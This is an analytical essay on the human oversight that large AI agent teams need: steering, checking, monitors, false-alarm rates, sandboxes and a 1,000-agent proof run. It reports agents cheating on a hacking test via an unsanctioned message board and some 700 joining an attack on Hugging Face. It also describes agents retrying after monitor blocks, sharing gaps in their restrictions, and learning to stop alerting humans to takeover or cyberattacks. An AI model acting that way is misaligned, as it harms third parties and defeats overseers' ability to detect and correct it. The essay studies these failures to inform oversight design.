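Compute can reveal facts that follow from what people already know. A program can calculate how a bridge will bend, because engineers know the laws that govern steel. If nobody has inspected a particular bridge, an agent could write a billion tokens about the likely age of the steel and the usual causes of cracks, and get a better estimate of the risk. But someone would still have to send a person or a sensor to find out whether the bridge has a hidden crack.

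Recorded facts are a smaller problem. Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that need specific factual knowledge from their basic exchange rate, since a model that never learned a date will not recover it by reasoning longer. An agent with a search tool can look the date up. If nobody has observed a fact, searching won't find it, and cheap compute helps only with choosing and interpreting the observations needed to establish it.

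A lack of reliable checks limits what compute can achieve, even when all the facts are available. Levin's search needs a test for when to stop, and so does any system that picks the best of many attempts. Suppose three siblings ask how to divide their parents' house, savings and furniture fairly. An agent can make sure that every proposal adds up and obeys the law. It can also write 10,000 proposals and have other agents rank them, but the ranking will reflect the model's standard of fairness, including any mistake that all its copies share. The siblings may disagree about whether the one who cared for their parents should receive more, and a longer calculation can't settle that because it has no test for the right answer.

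## How much human oversight large agent teams need

When a problem has no test for the right answer, as in the siblings' dispute over their parents' house, people have to judge the answers themselves. Even when a good test exists, someone has to decide what the agents should work on and what they may access or change. If this work grew as fast as the number of agents, there would soon be too few people to oversee them, even if compute were cheap enough to run more.

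Oversight involves four jobs, which grow for different reasons.

| Job | Example from mathematics | What makes the human effort grow |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Picking Navier–Stokes over another open question | The number of projects |
| Steering the work | Moving agents to a more promising approach | The number of projects, and how often each needs a decision that agents make badly |
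| Checking the result | Making sure the agents proved the intended statement | The number of results and the stakes, unless a reliable verifier exists |
| Preventing harm | Keeping agents out of other people's computers | The number of actions agents take, and the damage one action could do |

Choosing a problem takes the same effort whether ten agents or 10,000 will work on it. But because adding agents to a project eventually stops helping, cheap compute leads to more projects. Suppose a project gains almost nothing beyond 1,000 agents and takes them five days. A company with a million agents could then run 1,000 projects at once and would need 200 new ones every day. If a person takes a full day to choose a problem and describe it well, the company would need 200 people to do this.

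### How long agents can work without direction

Time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, give a rough idea of how often a project needs steering. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November results, in which the best public models succeed half the time on new, harder tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's largely software tasks it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

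How long people can leave an agent alone depends on how much failure they can accept. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of human work. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

0.5^(t/27).

The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. It would succeed at a month's work (160 hours) less than 2% of the time unless someone or something corrected it along the way. People therefore have to check its work much more often on projects where failure has serious consequences.

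A freeze would end the doubling of time horizons, so their present level would matter more than the trend, but the level is less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than other skilled people. Long tasks are expensive to time, and in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

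Horizons also seem to be much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates METR horizons from models' scores on another index, and some from differences between the tasks. But OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Someone who planned a project around the 27-hour figure would probably check on the agents too rarely.

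Some steering is needed because a model has misunderstood the request. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz finds the model most useful when the user sets up the task to need little judgement. A thousand agents working from a misread request would waste a thousand times as much compute as one. Cheap compute makes that waste affordable, but a person still has to notice the mistake and explain the task again.

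Better models reduce the human time a project needs. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training script run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on a task where progress is easy to measure, but it illustrates a kind of saving that would stop if models were frozen. People could then reduce their share of the work only through better harnesses and instructions.

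### Judging which research is worth doing

Models are weaker at deciding what to work on than at doing the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's November tests, which included tasks that depend on judgement. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

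Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured research judgement more directly in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model, Fable 5, picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so 77% of the time.

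Random guessing would score 50%, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the failure looks systematic. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time. If those pairs are among the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly they answer it. A vote among a thousand copies would not correct a preference they all share, although a better prompt might.

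People are also far from perfect judges of research. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions, and the 77% applies to pairs that the test's builders chose for being clear-cut. But adding reviewers can improve human judgement. If each reviewer were right 77% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 87% of the time and a majority of five 92%. Human reviewers' errors are not fully independent, but they are probably much less alike than those of copies of one model. This is one reason checking takes more effort when the stakes are higher. A hospital about to change a treatment, for example, will want more than one opinion.

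*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers published in four areas of computer science. In blind ratings, experts placed the AI proposals closest to the human ones in presentation and furthest behind in expected chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the agents were mostly not finding good ideas that people had missed. The agents were better at finding a field's general directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers go on to pursue.

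This weakens the case for having people set broad goals and leave the rest to agents, because people would keep the part of the choice that agents already handle fairly well and hand over the part that agents handle badly. Cheap compute could make up for some of this. If an experiment takes an hour on a computer, a team can try a hundred mediocre approaches and keep the one that works. Somebody still has to choose well when testing an approach takes a five-year drug trial, because the team can't try so many.

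### What a proof checker saves

Nobody has to read the 1.9 million lines of proof from the second Fermat run, because Lean has checked them. A mathematician has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. The time this takes doesn't depend on the length of the proof or the number of agents that wrote it.

A team of agents given an open-ended question, such as why students in one city leave school earlier than students in another, might return a 200-page report with 50 statistical analyses. Other agents could confirm that the programs run and that the numbers in the text match the tables. But someone also has to judge whether the two cities are comparable, whether the records leave out students who moved away, and whether the analyses answer the question. A wrong choice early on can undermine everything that follows, so a reviewer can't just read the conclusions. The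 work of reviewing grows with the length of the argument and the number of reports.

Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers and reinforcement learning works well. Models frozen today would therefore be strongest at work that needs little human checking.

Tests can only partly check a program, because they miss many faults. Anthropic describes a future in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, making it very hard to tell whether the models are acting as people intend. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Anthropic's researchers study a simpler version, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

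### Six million readers

People also can't oversee a large team by reading everything it writes. Suppose the agents write a trillion tokens a day, or about 750 billion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through

250 × 60 × 8 = 120,000 words,

or 160,000 tokens. Reading the whole output would take about 6.25 million people. At 50 tokens a second, about 230,000 agents could produce it, so each agent would need 27 full-time readers. Even the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes would take one person more than 3,000 years to read, at 250 working days a year.

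Approving actions is quicker than reading, but it fails for a similar reason. If 1,000 agents each asked permission for one action a minute, they would make 1.44 million requests a day. At five seconds per request, answering them would take 250 people working eight-hour days. Their answers might also be unreliable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission at each turn, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic came to regard the method as fallible, and people who approve almost every request can easily stop checking them.

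Sampling works well for finding common faults, such as agents that claim to have run tests when they haven't. By the same formula as for coverage, reading 300 randomly chosen actions gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of actions, whether the team has ten agents or a million. If each sample with its context is 2,000 tokens long, one person can read all 300 in less than four days. But sampling is almost useless for catching a single disastrous action. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one action in a million, people would need to read about three million samples.

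Only automated monitors can read everything a large agent team produces. At Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, so a monitor model of the same size could read a team's whole output once for about 20% of what it cost to write. If compute were very cheap, even several monitors per agent would be affordable.

### How many false alarms people would face

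A monitor that is nearly always right can still produce more false alarms than people can handle, because harmful actions are rare. Let A be the number of actions a day, h the share that are harmful, s the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. Then

alarms per day = A · [h·s + (1 − h)·f].

Suppose the team that writes a trillion tokens a day takes one action, such as running a command, for every 10,000 tokens, or 100 million actions a day. Suppose also that one action in a million is harmful and that the monitor catches 99% of those. Each day, it then raises 99 justified alarms and misses one harmful action. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the numbers are roughly as follows.

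| Harmless actions flagged (f) | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 0.01% | 10,400 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,040 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% | 105 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 9% | 11 |

With f at 0.1%, a reviewer who handles 96 alarms a day would see a real one about every ten days, which makes it difficult to stay alert. Twice as many agents would mean twice as many alarms, so this part of oversight does grow with the size of the team.

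A second monitor could recheck each alarm before a person sees it. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the 0.1% row, reviewers would have about 1,000 left. But a second copy of the same model would probably flag the same harmless commands, since copies share their mistakes. People can also set a monitor to raise fewer alarms, but it will then usually miss more harmful actions.

Another option is to block flagged actions automatically, without human review. In Anthropic's biology safeguards for Fable 5, when a classifier (a smaller AI system that sorts requests) detects a restricted biology task, the request goes to a less capable model. Anthropic expected this to redirect many legitimate biologists' requests by mistake, and accepted that because misuse could be catastrophic.

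When a monitor blocks a harmless action by mistake, the agent mostly just has to do some extra work, which hardly matters if compute is cheap. But an agent blocked from doing something harmful may keep trying. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful actions, and its misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through. The harness therefore has to count each agent's blocked actions and stop the agent after a few. Repeated blocks are also a much better reason to call a person than a single alarm.

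### Safeguards in the 1,000-agent run

As Martin describes, each of the 1,000 agents in Anthropic's second Fermat run worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no internet access. The only connection to the outside was a gateway that passed requests to the model, the shared database and the code repository. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed each of the team's actions.

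The sandbox limits the damage an action can do. The classifier can stop a harmful action in time, but it has to decide quickly. The monitor reviews an agent's whole history later, so it can detect a series of steps that look innocent individually but suspicious together, though the harm may already have happened by then. If the classifier and the monitor each missed 1% of harmful actions independently, both would miss only one in 10,000, but if they tended to miss the same actions, both could miss nearly one in 100.

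Engineers designed the sandbox once and the harness made 1,000 copies, so this part of the work hardly grew with the number of agents. The task also suited strict isolation. Agents can write a proof without ordering supplies, sending emails or changing a live website, but many useful tasks require actions like these.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown with agents' abilities and access. A year before the article, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine. In April 2026, however, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could do too much damage. Under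 a freeze, the models themselves would stop becoming more dangerous, but people could still raise the risk by giving them wider access, larger budgets and bigger teams.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR (2026), which investigated with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test between 7 and 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort to cheat.

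The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Before the investigation, people believed that only one or two agents were involved. The investigators pointed out gaps in their transcripts, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set in mid-August. Without full records, people can badly misjudge the size of an incident even after it happens.

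Running more agents makes it harder to keep them isolated. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its restrictions. A single agent probably won't find one, but among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one does is 70%. To keep that chance below 1%, each agent's chance would have to be below about one in 120,000. If the agents can also communicate, one that finds a gap can tell the others, so the same sharing that helps them solve hard problems also helps them get around their restrictions.

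OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test. Agents often have a score to maximise, so the incident is relevant to ordinary projects too. A hacking test is unusually risky, though, because the agents have both the skill to break into systems and a reason to try.

### When agents stop telling people

Large teams would be easier to oversee if agents reported one another's misconduct, since in a team of 1,000 there would nearly always be a witness. Zarov and colleagues tested for such reporting while training Avalon-M1-Mini to work in teams. Their three scenarios were an attempt to take control from humans, a cyberattack, and a doctored safety report.

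The agents almost always refused to take part. None took control from humans or joined the cyberattack, and at every stage of training at least 99% of the agents playing the engineer refused to sign the doctored report. But as training went on, agents alerted humans to the takeover and the cyberattack less often. They also alerted humans to the doctored report less often in the middle of training, though that rate later recovered.

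Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They suspect it arose because training rewarded the team's results but never reporting to people outside the team, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. Avalon-M1-Mini is also much less capable than the best models, so the result may not apply to them. If it does, a larger team would not help oversight much, because the copies would all have learned not to report to outsiders.

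The researchers plan to try rewarding reports during training, which a freeze would prevent. Under looser readings of the freeze, engineers could instead have the harness copy all messages between agents to a monitor, so that oversight would not depend on agents choosing to report. The monitor would produce its own false alarms.

### Can people step back?

Some developers think people can already limit their role to setting goals and checking occasionally. In *Fences, not Sandboxes*, the programmer Yegge (2026) describes building a video game with 50 to 60 agents, whose tokens would cost about $4,000 a day at public prices. Eighteen long-running instances of Fable 5 act as department heads and direct the rest. Only five of the agents talk to people, of whom there are about ten. Yegge expects that laws will eventually govern AI systems instead of programs that try to contain them, and thinks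 the current focus on containment makes sense for weaker models with poor judgement.

In another game developer's account, highly autonomous work can succeed because the team can undo a faulty change in 30 seconds and an alert automatically assigns an agent to deal with each fault. Willison finds that this works surprisingly well for a game, but has trouble imagining it for software where mistakes have more serious consequences. A team could not undo a wrong payment to a stranger or a leaked medical record that quickly. The second Fermat run is also good evidence for reducing human oversight, but it was another favourable case, with a proof checker, a closed environment and intermediate goals that people had supplied.

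The opposing position is that a team should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and judge its work. Its supporters can point to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents cooperated on a large scale without permission, and to the weak results on research judgement. Anthropic also warns that today's institutions assume human-speed oversight is sufficient, while interactions between agents may come to outnumber those that involve people.

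A rule requiring human review in every project would limit how much agents could speed up work. By Amdahl's law, if people's decisions take up 5% of a project's original duration and the agents have to wait for them, the project can go at most 20 times as fast. The rule would slow down a search for a formal proof, where human review adds little, as much as the design of a new drug. It would also help only if reviewers could recognise bad work, and the researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed about which ones were good.

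A more selective rule would require human judgement only for irreversible actions and for results that no verifier can check. Agents could then prove theorems or test programs in closed environments at almost any scale, while a person would still have to approve a drug trial or a change to a power grid. How far a frozen model could be used would depend on how much of the world's work agents could do without human approval, and on whether overseers can tell in advance which actions are reversible.

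If the model were frozen, overseers could keep adding to their evidence about how it behaves. Today, each new model behaves somewhat differently, so evidence about an old one soon loses its value. After checking three million randomly sampled actions from a frozen model and finding none harmful, overseers could be 95% confident that fewer than one action in a million is harmful, as long as the agents kept doing similar work in a similar harness. New notes, new tools or a larger team would weaken that assurance, even with the same weights.
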